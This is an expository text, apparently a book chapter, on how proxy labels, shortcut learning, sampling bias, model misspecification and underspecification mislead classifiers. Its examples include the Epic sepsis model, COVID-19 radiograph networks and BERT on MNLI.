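As Obermeyer and colleagues note in passing, policing algorithms predict measured crime, which also reflects closer scrutiny of some groups. This weakens the defence that COMPAS scores meant the same thing for Black and white defendants. If the records show only the reoffending that police discovered, equal calibration on those records doesn't guarantee equal calibration on actual reoffending, just as equal costs did not mean equal health.

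The arrest proxy is harder to check than the cost proxy. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare scores with blood tests, but an undiscovered offence leaves no entry in a defendant's file. Victim surveys can give some indication of how much crime an area's arrest figures miss, but they rarely show whether a particular defendant committed any of it. The share missed probably also varies by type of offence, since police are much more likely to learn of a murder than of drug possession.

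Some outcomes are missing from the data because an earlier decision determined whose outcomes could be observed. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) lists this problem, called *selective labels*, among those known to affect models for decision support. For example, a defendant whom a judge keeps in jail can't be arrested on the street, so the records can't show what that person would have done if released.

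### Sepsis as doctors recognise it

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States, and early treatment saves lives. It is also hard to recognise while it develops, so an automatic warning would be useful, but correct labels are difficult to obtain.

Epic Systems, which supplies hospital record software, released the first version of its Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic's developers counted patients as sepsis cases if hospitals had billed them for sepsis, and set the time of onset as when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The label therefore recorded whether and when doctors recognised sepsis. A model that learns this label well predicts what doctors will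 recognise, including their delays and omissions.

Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations in 2018 and 2019, using a definition of sepsis closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The AUROC was 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis.

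In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) observed that the model's inputs include antibiotics, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor had already started treatment. They studied 77,582 hospitalizations, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 84.8% of those 3,766, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria for sepsis.

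The AUROC was 0.87 for all predictions up to discharge, 0.62 for only those made before the patient met the criteria, and 0.47 for only those made before the first relevant order. In that last case, the model flagged 20% of the patients who developed sepsis, and 95% of the patients it flagged did not develop it.

Part of that fall occurs because less is known about a patient early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without information about doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, a drop of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model. This suggests that early prediction is hard for any model, but that Epic's depended more on what doctors had done.

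Epic responded in Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*) that other organisations had published evidence of better patient outcomes. One before-and-after study did report 44% lower odds of death from sepsis in hospital after alerts were introduced. But it used billing codes to identify cases, and a hospital that becomes more aware of sepsis may record more mild cases, which would by itself lower the death rate.

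### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new model that each hospital system trains on its own patients. Its label is Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that requires a suspected infection and new organ dysfunction. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested both versions on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems. The new model's AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old one's was between 0.65 and 0.84. When they counted only predictions made before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, the new model's AUROC was still between 0.80 and 0.90. The new model seems to rely much less on doctors' orders than the old one. False alarms remained common, and at a cut-off set to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

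The label still depends partly on doctors' decisions. A case counts as a suspected infection only if it includes a laboratory culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. If everyone overlooks a patient's sepsis, this test counts the patient as a negative and a model's flag as a false alarm. An alert could also lead a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that turn a patient into a recorded case. Wong and colleagues considered this possibility but found that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change after the new model was introduced.

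Another evaluation avoided the influence of alerts by hiding the scores from clinicians. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new model on 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals and compared its scores with three definitions. The AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3 (5,832 cases), 0.85 under the CDC's surveillance definition (3,881 cases) and 0.94 under the definition based on Medicare's quality measure (2,366 cases). The patients and scores were the same for all three, so the differences come entirely from the reference label.

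Dutta and colleagues also repeated the check on early predictions, but the result was less clear. For Sepsis-3, the AUROC didn't fall when they kept only predictions made before orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics. It fell to 0.75 when they kept only those made before the first order for lactate, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis. In their discussion, they nevertheless report no significant loss of performance before clinical recognition. At the four systems Wong and colleagues studied, the same restriction lowered the AUROC by at most 0.02, and it is unclear why the result at Mass General Brigham was so different.

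The label may also come too late to be useful. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and said when they would start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before Sepsis-3 onset. Dutta and colleagues' median warning came 3.4 hours before onset, at the cut-off that best balanced missed cases and false alarms. The two studies had different patients, and a written case is easier to judge than a patient on a busy ward, but a warning can come before the labelled onset and still come after a careful doctor would have started antibiotics.

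### Labels computed from the inputs

Sepsis-3 measures organ dysfunction with the SOFA score, which grades six organ systems by fixed thresholds. The liver grade depends only on the level of bilirubin in the blood, and ranges from 0 for levels up to 1.2 to 4 for levels above 11.9. Riezler and Hagmann use this example in *Validity* to explain *circular* labels, which a fixed rule computes from measurements that are also among the model's inputs.

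A model that receives bilirubin and learns to predict the liver grade only has to find four cut-offs. It can be perfectly accurate, even on new patients, without learning anything beyond what is in the scoring manual. Other inputs that might have given an early sign of liver trouble contribute nothing, because bilirubin already determines the grade. The model may fail on a patient who has no bilirubin result. Riezler and Hagmann cite a review of 22 studies of machine learning for sepsis, 21 of which computed the labels by fixed rules of this sort.

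Riezler and Hagmann found the same effect in a search engine for patents. In the training data, an older patent counted as relevant if the new one cited it, and some systems also use citations as an input. When they fitted a simple model to such data, three citation indicators completely accounted for the relevance labels. Measures of text similarity added nothing, although a searcher would need similarity for a new application that has no citations yet.

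Forecasting reduces the problem, because tomorrow's bilirubin is not among today's inputs. But bilirubin usually changes little from one measurement to the next, and many datasets fill a missing value by copying the previous one, so a model can still forecast tomorrow's grade quite accurately by repeating today's. Scoring the model only on patients whose bilirubin is still normal when it makes the forecast would be more informative.

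## What if an easier cue predicts the label?

A classifier can also go wrong when every training label is correct, if it learns a *shortcut*, which is a cue that predicts the training label in the available data but isn't part of the target property. For example, if every melanoma in the training images has surgeon's ink beside it, the classifier can learn to respond to the ink.

### How collecting scans creates a shortcut

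Suppose hospital A supplies 1,000 chest radiographs of people with COVID-19, and hospital B supplies 1,000 of people without it. Technicians at both hospitals add a small letter to each image to show which side of the body is which, but the style of the letter differs between hospitals. The images also differ in contrast and in how the patients stand. A radiologist would ignore these differences, but in the pooled dataset, every consistent difference between the hospitals is also a difference between infected and uninfected people.

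Suppose the lungs show signs of disease in 70% of the positive images and similar signs in 5% of the negative ones. A classifier that uses only the lungs will be right 82.5% of the time. One that uses only the letter will be right every time. Training reduces the penalty for wrong answers, and that penalty doesn't depend on which part of the image the classifier used, so training favours the letter.

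The letter can also hold back the learning of anything else. Take a simple model that multiplies each image feature *x*ⱼ by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum to a probability *p*. With log loss, the slope of the penalty with respect to that weight is

(*p* − *y*) × *x*ⱼ

where *y* is 1 for a positive image and 0 for a negative one. An untrained model starts with *p* near 0.5, so the first factor for a positive image is −0.5. Once the letter has brought *p* up to 0.99, the factor is −0.01, and the weights on the lung features get a push one-fiftieth as large.

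The usual test will not reveal the problem. If the developers hold back a random fifth of the 2,000 images, those images come from the same two hospitals, and the letter predicts their labels too. At a third hospital that uses one style of letter for everybody, the same classifier would give every patient the same answer. (More scans from A and B would not help, because none of them would contradict the letter.)

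Real datasets usually contain a weaker version of this. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used radiographs from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. Ranking the images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861 for pneumonia. Neural networks could recognise the hospital in more than 99.9% of images.

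A network trained to detect pneumonia on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Its AUROC was only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. The pooled figure of 0.931 is higher because it includes many comparisons between a Mount Sinai patient with pneumonia and an NIH patient without it, which the network can get right by recognising the hospital. The Indiana figure is imprecise, since only 39 of those images showed pneumonia. But Zech and colleagues also resampled the training data to vary only the rates of pneumonia, and a roughly tenfold difference between the hospitals improved the internal score but not the Indiana score.

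### COVID-19 in chest radiographs

In 2020 several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in radiographs very accurately. Many had taken all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another, as in the example of hospitals A and B. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) call this near worst-case confounding. They copied the approach to find out what such networks learn.

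Their first dataset combined 112,120 negative radiographs from the NIH Clinical Center with 408 positive ones from an online repository, which had collected them from websites and figures in scientific papers. The second, meant to be a fairer case, combined 96,270 negative and 1,596 positive radiographs from the region of Valencia in Spain, all published by one research team. But the negatives came from a single hospital and the positives from several, and the two collections covered different periods.

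The network trained on the first dataset had an AUROC of 0.992 on new images from that dataset and 0.76 on the Spanish images. The network trained on the Spanish images scored 0.995 on new Spanish images and 0.70 on the first dataset. DeGrave and colleagues describe the first drop as a loss of half the predictive performance. That is about right if performance is measured from chance, which is 0.5, since the score fell from 0.492 above chance to 0.26 above it. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021), where the researchers worked, reported the drop as a halving of accuracy, but AUROC is not accuracy.

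A large network might be unusually prone to shortcuts, but two simpler models had the same gap. The gap might instead have arisen because the task changed between datasets. Images chosen for publication probably show the disease clearly, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected person's lungs can look normal. But the gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it.

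The researchers then looked for the features that the networks used. Saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to an output, sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also frequently highlighted arrows, the letters that mark left and right, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. The researchers also trained other networks to redraw negative images so that they resembled positive ones, and vice versa. These networks changed the opacity of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but often changed the letters and image borders too.

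Neither method proves that a feature affects the output, so DeGrave and colleagues edited the images directly. In one test, they swapped the letters between a positive and a negative radiograph. The negative image's log odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, which raised the predicted probability from about one in a million to almost one half. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. By the reported P value, only four of those swaps raised the score as much. In another test, they moved a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in positive images, and the log odds rose by about 6.5. That was not enough to change the label to positive, but a patient's position shouldn't affect the score.

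Such models probably did little harm to patients. DeGrave told the Allen School that their clinical use was likely "rare or nonexistent", because hospitals normally diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test.

### A new hospital can share the shortcut

External testing revealed the problem here because some of the cues stopped working in the other dataset, but other cues could work in both. If men make up 60% of the positive patients and 40% of the negative ones, a classifier that detects only sex will have an AUROC of 0.60 at every hospital with that imbalance. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex with an AUROC of about 0.95 or more, even in the dataset they had not been trained on. Shoulder position also differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both datasets.

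They conclude that signs of disease account for less than half of the networks' performance. Half of that performance disappeared at the new hospitals, and shared shortcuts may explain some of what was left. The inference is reasonable, but they did not measure how much of the remaining 0.26 came from shared shortcuts.

A cue that networks can recognise in every dataset may not work as a shortcut in all of them. Networks could identify the direction of the X-ray beam in both datasets. In the first, the beam passed from front to back in 40% of the negative images and 26% of the images in the repository that supplied the positives. In the Spanish data, it did so in about 5% of the negatives and 58% of the positives. A model that learned to use the beam's direction in one dataset would therefore have done worse in the other.

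A better remedy is to collect positive and negative images from the same places at the same time. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) compared two models trained on datasets of similar size. One used COVIDx, a public collection popular with computer scientists. The other used radiographs from Henry Ford Health in Michigan, where positive and negative patients came from the same hospitals between March and October 2020.

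| Training data | AUROC on the dataset's own test images | AUROC on three outside datasets |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Henry Ford Health | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.79 |

A buyer who had only the internal scores would choose the wrong model. The Henry Ford result also suggests that 0.78 is closer to what these networks could achieve, and that the near-perfect scores were a warning sign. It doesn't prove that the second model uses only the lungs, since all four datasets could share an imbalance in age or sex.

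Zhang and colleagues also identified two of the shortcuts in COVIDx. They split 46,894 radiographs with no disease into two random groups and altered the sharpness of one group. A network trained to tell the groups apart could learn only the difference in sharpness. When they applied it to COVIDx without further training, it separated COVID-19 patients from the others with an AUROC of 0.84. A network trained the same way on contrast scored 0.81. On the three outside datasets, both networks scored between 0.45 and 0.56. Differences in sharpness and contrast are harder to remove than a stray letter because they affect the whole image, and radiologists also rely on contrast to recognise disease.

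### Beer and beans in the knee

A network that finds COVID-19 in a chest radiograph is believable, so the shortcut is easy to miss. For a study in *Scientific Reports*, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling chose a result that few people would believe. They trained networks on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American research project, to predict whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. ZME Science gives the accuracy as 63% for beans and 73% for beer, and *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes the accuracy for beans as moderate. These figures mean little without the share of patients who avoided each item, since always giving the more common answer might be right just as often.

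Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* reports the researchers' explanation that the networks used differences such as the X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site. Suppose that 30% of patients at one clinic avoid beer and 60% do at another of the same size. A network that recognises the clinic can answer "drinks beer" for everyone at the first and "avoids beer" for everyone at the second. It will be right 65% of the time without using any information about the knee, whereas giving every patient the same answer would be right at most 55% of the time.

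Removing such cues helped only slightly. Hill told Dartmouth Health that when the team prevented a network from learning one cue, the network learned another it had previously ignored. The networks could even predict the year an X-ray was taken.

But a surprising prediction may also have a biological basis. Men's and women's bones differ, so a network can recognise sex from a radiograph. If men in the study drank more beer than women, the network could predict beer drinking partly from the size of the knee. Body weight might also be a cue. The network would then be using real biological information about sex or weight, but its success would not show that beer leaves a trace in the joint. DeGrave gave the Allen School a similar example of a system that estimates that a patient is elderly and predicts a higher risk of COVID-19. That prediction may be sound, but a doctor who takes it for a finding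 in the lungs has misunderstood it.

Researchers can separate these explanations by changing which patients they compare. If the network recognises equipment, its advantage over the baseline should disappear among patients X-rayed at the same clinic on the same machine in the same year. If it recognises sex or weight, the advantage should remain in that comparison but disappear among patients of the same sex and similar weight. An advantage that remained in both comparisons would be more interesting, though some unmeasured difference between the patients could still explain it. Repeated X-rays of people who gave up beer would be stronger evidence.

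Saliency maps are a poor guide in such cases. Hill and colleagues' networks for refried beans also produced saliency maps, which *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* calls spurious. *Mask of Truth*, which covered parts of medical images to see what networks needed, says that with photographs of the eye, a network may concentrate on the correct region and still use the wrong feature within it.

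How much of this evidence is needed depends on prior knowledge. Doctors already know that pneumonia changes the lungs, but nobody knows of a mechanism by which beans would change the knee. Hill said the "burden of proof just goes way up" for the discovery of new patterns in medicine. (Predicting an implausible label can also be a general test of a dataset.) A plausible mechanism isn't enough, however, since COVID-19 does alter the lungs and the COVID-19 networks still relied heavily on other things.

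### Word overlap in place of meaning

With text, a tester can write examples that separate a cue from the target property. One sentence *entails* another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge." A program could get this pair right by working out who paid whom, or by noticing that every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) tested which of these methods popular models had learned.

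The models had trained on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs that crowd workers helped to write. Among pairs in which the second sentence used only words from the first, 2,158 had labels that fitted the rule "shared words mean entailment" and 261 had labels that contradicted it, so the rule is right for 89% of them. The exceptions are only weak evidence against the rule, because in 133 of them the first sentence contains a negation that the second lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", and a model can handle those by learning an additional rule about negation.

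McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 new pairs from templates, and the overlap rule gave the wrong answer for half of them. In one of those, "The doctors visited the lawyer" was followed by "The lawyer visited the doctors." BERT, then one of the best language models, scored 84% on MNLI's own test. On the new pairs that broke the rule, guessing would have scored 50%. BERT scored 16% when the second sentence rearranged the words of the first, 4% when it was an unbroken run of those words, and 16% when it was a complete grammatical unit within the first sentence.

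BERT never gave the right answer when the two sentences differed only in having their subject and object swapped. In other research, it had done well on grammatical tasks that require telling subjects from objects. The researchers therefore attributed much of the failure to MNLI, which did little to train the model to use distinctions it could already represent. Adding pairs like theirs to the training data reduced the problem.

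### Larger models and broader pretraining

BERT is small by today's standards, and later models seem to depend less on such cues. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) compared BERT with RoBERTa, which has a similar design but trained on much more text before learning MNLI. The researchers had a language model propose superficial cues and kept those that predicted a label in the data. For example, the odds of a "contradiction" label are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. They then rewrote sentences to remove each cue while keeping the relation between the two sentences, and measured whether the model's probability for the associated label fell.

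BERT relied on nine of ten cues and RoBERTa on six. RoBERTa was unaffected by the cues for contradiction that BERT used. Its broader pretraining seems to have reduced its reliance on shortcuts.

Using a larger model also appears to help. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 paper by Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar titled "Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training".

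Today's large models still seem to benefit from easy cues. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) corrupted the text of sentence pairs and found that every system it tested kept much more of its performance on MNLI than on ANLI, a set whose writers tried to fool models. The models might have memorised MNLI, so the researchers hid a word and asked Qwen3.8-27B to supply it. It succeeded in 43% to 70% of cases, but mostly by copying the word from the other sentence of the pair. This is weak evidence of memorisation, so cues that survive the corruption are a more likely explanation.

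In *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025), language models tended to do better on datasets whose text pairs had more words in common. This correlation doesn't show that the models relied on word overlap, because pairs with more overlap may also be easier to understand.

The evidence from radiographs is less encouraging. DeGrave and colleagues' main network was pretrained on a large database of ordinary photographs but still learned the shortcuts. Zhang and colleagues used five types of network, with 8 million to 138 million parameters, and all five learned the artificial differences in sharpness and contrast perfectly. Scale may help a language model because MNLI contains some counterexamples and a better model can learn more from them, but there are none to learn from when a cue matches the label in every training image. *SHORTKIT-ML* points out that shortcuts in a large pretrained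 model's internal representations can carry over to each task it is used for, so relying on one such model for many tasks may also spread the problem.

### Removing shortcuts

Deleting the examples that teach a shortcut works badly. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (2025) removed from MNLI all entailment pairs with high word overlap and all contradiction pairs with a negation in the second sentence. A model trained normally on the remaining pairs scored 54.3% on McCoy and colleagues' pairs, where always answering "entailment" scores 50%, and only 58.9% on MNLI. One reason may be that the deletion creates the opposite shortcut, since high overlap in the remaining pairs is a sign that the label is not entailment.

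The paper's proposed method blends a model's internal representations of typical examples with those of rarer examples that have the same label. On the same reduced data, it scored 71.9% on McCoy and colleagues' pairs and 65.3% on MNLI.

Ravuru and Srivastava instead retrained only BERT's last layer, using a sample in which no cue favoured any label. This raised its score on McCoy and colleagues' pairs from 52.4% to 65.0%, which is still closer to guessing than to a perfect score. Since the earlier layers did not change, they must already have contained some of the information that BERT had failed to use. An earlier version of the method, which used hand-labelled groups, reached 70.1% accuracy for the worst-served group on a task of detecting toxic comments. The new version matched that without human labels for the cues.

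*A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trains a network on chest radiographs and penalises it for concentrating on areas outside the lungs or depending too much on brightness, texture or shape alone. The network's F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive outputs that are correct, rose from 0.899 to 0.931. But the training and test images came from the same pooled collection, drawn from many hospitals and countries, so any shortcut in that collection would have raised the test score too. The researchers also added altered copies of images to the smaller classes before they split the data, so some test images had near-duplicates in the training set unless each image was kept with its copies. Keeping the network's attention on the lungs would not remove a difference in sharpness or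 contrast, which also appears there. Scores from hospitals outside the collection, with both groups of patients from the same place, would be better evidence that the method works.

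## Why might more data not help?

Developers often respond to a disappointing classifier by collecting more cases. This helps if chance caused the errors, since chance errors tend to cancel as cases accumulate, but other errors remain at any sample size. For example, more scans from hospitals A and B would not teach a classifier to ignore the letter on each image, and more bills would not show which patients had gone without care.

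### Random error and bias

Suppose that half the adults in a country have had a vaccine, and a researcher estimates the share by surveying *n* of them. If every adult is equally likely to answer, the estimate varies from one survey to the next only by chance. The typical size of this variation is the standard error:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*)

This is 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 people and 0.05 points for a million.

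Now suppose that vaccinated people are more willing to answer, so that 55% of the people who would respond have had the vaccine. The extra 5 points are a bias that does not shrink as the survey grows, because every new answer comes from the same pool. The survey's typical error is √(bias² + standard error²), which is 5.2 points for 1,000 answers and 5.0 for a million. An unbiased random sample of 100 people has a standard error of 5 points, so it is about as accurate as the biased survey of a million.

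The large survey is also more misleading, because it gives a false impression of precision. Researchers usually report a 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. With 100 biased answers, the interval is wide enough to include the true 50% about 83% of the time. With 1,000, it includes the true value about 11% of the time. With a million, it runs from roughly 54.9% to 55.1% and practically never includes the true value.

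*Are We There Yet?* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) found this problem in surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. It compared a survey run with Facebook, which had about 250,000 responses a week, with a Census Bureau survey of about 75,000 and an Axios-Ipsos poll of about 1,000. The two larger surveys were biased. Another version of the study, *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (2021), puts the Facebook survey's error at 17 points by May 2021. A simple random sample of the same size would have a margin of error of at most 0.2 points.

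*Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports a similar result from India. Between May and September 2021, a survey with a median of 25,000 responses overestimated vaccination with an average error of 37%, compared with 14% for a survey of 2,700. The smaller survey used a designed sample and the larger one did not. This probably explains the larger error, which the extra responses did not cause.

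A larger test set measures more precisely how often a classifier's output *ŷ* matches the recorded label *y*, but it doesn't change how often *y* matches the property *z* that the label names.

### The closest available model

Bias can also come from the model. A statistical model is a family of probability distributions, one for each setting of its adjustable numbers, or parameters. In *Misspecification in Statistical Models*, Shalizi (2026) calls a model well-specified if the family includes the distribution that produced the data, and misspecified otherwise. He adds that there are very few situations in which we should think our models are well-specified.

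For example, a model with a single parameter might assign every patient the same probability of having a disease. If a clinic sees equal numbers of young and old patients, and the risk is 10% for the young and 50% for the old, no setting of the parameter gives the right probability for both groups.

The standard way to fit such a model is maximum likelihood, which chooses the setting that makes the recorded data most probable. (For a classifier, this is the same as minimising log loss.) Here it gives the overall rate, 30%, which is wrong for every patient. A million more records from the same clinic would only bring the estimate closer to 30%. At a clinic where nine patients in ten are old, the same procedure would give 46%.

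White (1982) gave a general account of such cases in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, building on earlier work by Huber and Berk. As the data grow, the estimate converges to the setting whose distribution is closest to the true one, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the average of log(*g*/*f*) over cases drawn from the true distribution, where *g* and *f* are the probabilities that the true distribution and the model give each case. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

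Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, outlines why this is so. With enough data, the average log-likelihood of a setting *θ* approaches

E[log *f*(*x*|*θ*)] = E[log *g*(*x*)] − divergence of *f*(*x*|*θ*) from *g*(*x*)

where the averages are over cases drawn from *g*. The first term on the right does not depend on *θ*, so the setting that makes the data most probable is also the one with the smallest divergence. In a well-specified model, the smallest divergence is zero and the estimate converges to the truth. (The proof requires some technical conditions, including that only one setting is closest.)

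The closest model may still be far from the truth, and it is closest only for the population that supplied the data. White also showed that the standard significance tests become invalid under misspecification, and offered replacements that solve part of the problem. Ding's textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) explains that robust standard errors remain correct for a misspecified linear model, but then describe uncertainty about the best linear approximation. In the clinic example, a correct interval would be a narrow one around 30%.

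Bayesian methods, which start with a range of candidate models and shift probability towards those that fit the data, have the same limitation. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) showed that the probability concentrates near the candidates with the smallest divergence from the truth. If the candidates neither include the true distribution nor come arbitrarily close to it, more data concentrates the probability around false models.

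### A line fitted to a curve

Suppose the true relation between two quantities is *y* = *x*², and an analyst fits a straight line by least squares. The best slope is the covariance of *x* and *y* divided by the variance of *x*. If the data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the covariance and variance are both 1/12, so the slope is 1. The line must also pass through the averages of *x* and *y*, which are 1/2 and 1/3, so the line is *y* = *x* − 1/6. If the data are spread evenly between 1 and 2, the same calculation gives *y* = 3*x* − 13/6.

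Each line fits its own data well. The first accounts for 94% of the variance in *y*, and the second for 99%. Each would therefore score highly on held-out cases from the same range. But at *x* = 3, where the true value is 9, the first line predicts 2.83 and the second predicts 6.83.

Even the direction of the relationship can depend on the range. In Ding's version of the example, data between −1 and 0 give a downward slope, and data between −1 and 1 give a flat line at 1/3. Three analysts with unlimited data from different ranges could report that *x* raises *y*, that it lowers *y*, and that it has no linear effect.

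*Models as Approximations I* (2014) proves that the best-fitting line is the same wherever the inputs fall if, and only if, the average of *y* is a linear function of *x*. Standard regression theory often treats the inputs as fixed and ignores their distribution. *Assumption Lean Regression* (2018) calls it perilous to ignore the distribution when the model is misspecified.

More data can at least help an analyst notice the problem. Between 0 and 1, the curve lies above the fitted line at both ends and below it in the middle. Ding recommends plotting the errors against the inputs to look for such a pattern, which is easier to see through the noise in a larger sample. But this check uses the errors in predicting *y*, so it would not reveal that *y* is a poor stand-in for *z*.

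### Inferring something nobody recorded

In many applications, the data doesn't include the quantity of interest. Steinhardt, in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*, extends the argument about the line to latent variables, which are variables in a model that nobody observes. For instance, economists use people's purchases to infer how much they value different goods. Such a model uses information about the buyer and the goods to assign each good a "utility", and predicts that people will usually choose the good with the higher utility. Fitting the model to purchases also produces estimates of utility.

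Steinhardt's example is a model of drink purchases that leaves out the temperature, although people prefer cold drinks on warm days. To put numbers on it, suppose that half the days are hot. On hot days 80% of customers buy a cold drink instead of a hot one, and on cool days 20% do. A common model of choice sets

probability of buying the cold drink = 1 / (1 + e^−*u*)

where *u* is the utility of the cold drink minus that of the hot one. The true *u* is 1.39 on hot days and −1.39 on cool days. Without the temperature, the model has to explain an overall share of 50%, so it estimates *u* as 0. This would mean that customers are indifferent, when on any given day most of them have a clear preference. A million more purchases would give the same estimate.

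The model's predictions of *y* would still look good as long as half the days are hot, because it would correctly forecast that half of all customers will buy a cold drink. In a summer with 90% hot days, the true share would rise to 74%, but the forecast would stay at 50%.

Adding other inputs can make the inferred preferences worse. Suppose that half the customers buy sunscreen on hot days and a tenth do on cool days, and that on any given day sunscreen buyers are as likely as other customers to choose a cold drink. Because most sunscreen sales are on hot days, 70% of sunscreen buyers in the data choose a cold drink, compared with 41% of other customers. The model would infer that people who buy sunscreen prefer cold drinks. A shop that relied on this and stocked extra cold drinks for a winter sunscreen promotion would be left with unsold drinks.

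Steinhardt writes that when an input is missing, a recorded input can stand in for it, the estimated utilities can move closer together, or the model's estimates of utility can become less certain. He expects a mixture of all three in practice, and therefore systematic errors in what the model implies about buyers.

When a straight line is the wrong model for the data, there is no "true" slope to recover, but a buyer's preferences can be real even when the model of them is wrong. A model can predict purchases well without having found those preferences. Calling an inferred variable "utility", "anger" or "need" does not make it the person's utility, anger or need. Steinhardt notes that a person's preferences may not even have the form of a utility function.

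Steinhardt proposes the stricter standard that an inferred variable should support good predictions in many situations, including some that have not occurred. For example, an estimate of how much bidders value timber should predict how they would bid under new auction rules. He accepts that this would force the variable to match reality only in aspects that could affect something measurable in one of those situations. He also says it's unclear how to train a model this way, because situations that have not occurred supply no data.

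### Two rules that always agree

Unlimited data can also fail to give the right answer when the model is well-specified, meaning that the correct rule is among those it can represent. In the earlier example, surgeons inked a line beside every melanoma and no other lesion. A flexible neural network can represent the intended rule, which is based on the lesion's structure, but a rule based on the ink incurs the same penalty on every training image, whether there are a thousand images or a billion. Statisticians say that the intended rule is not identifiable from such data.

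More data of the same kind can help if the ink and the diagnosis occasionally disagree. If they disagree in one image per thousand, a set of 1,000 images has a 37% chance of containing no exception, but a set of a million will contain about 1,000. Training still favors the right rule only weakly, because switching to it raises accuracy by just a tenth of a percentage point. The same difficulty has arisen in experiments on detecting whether a language model represents truth, where truth and another property coincided in the training statements.

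D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, give an example from epidemics. A standard model divides a population into people who are susceptible, infected or recovered. It has two parameters: the transmission rate *β* and the average number of days *D* for which a person remains infectious. Early in an epidemic, when almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at a rate of approximately

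*β* − 1/*D*

The early case counts determine this difference but not *β* and *D* separately. The growth rate is 0.25 a day if *β* is 0.5 and *D* is 4 days, and also if *β* is 0.35 and *D* is 10 days. Both settings fit the early counts equally well, but the predicted share of the population infected at the peak is about 15% for the first and about 36% for the second. D'Amour and colleagues show a pair of settings whose predicted peaks differ by orders of magnitude.

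The data came from the same model that was then fitted to them, so misspecification cannot explain the bad forecasts. The forecast depended on the value of *D* at which the fitting procedure happened to start. In practice, epidemiologists narrow down the parameters with other evidence, using measurements of the virus in patients for *D* and studies of how often people meet for *β*.

### Equal scores and different behaviour

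Deep neural networks often have more parameters than training cases, which lets many different parameter settings fit the data equally well. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out cases from the same source as the training data. They looked for this by training copies of a model that differed only in the random seed, which sets arbitrary choices such as the starting values of the weights, and then testing the copies on unfamiliar cases.

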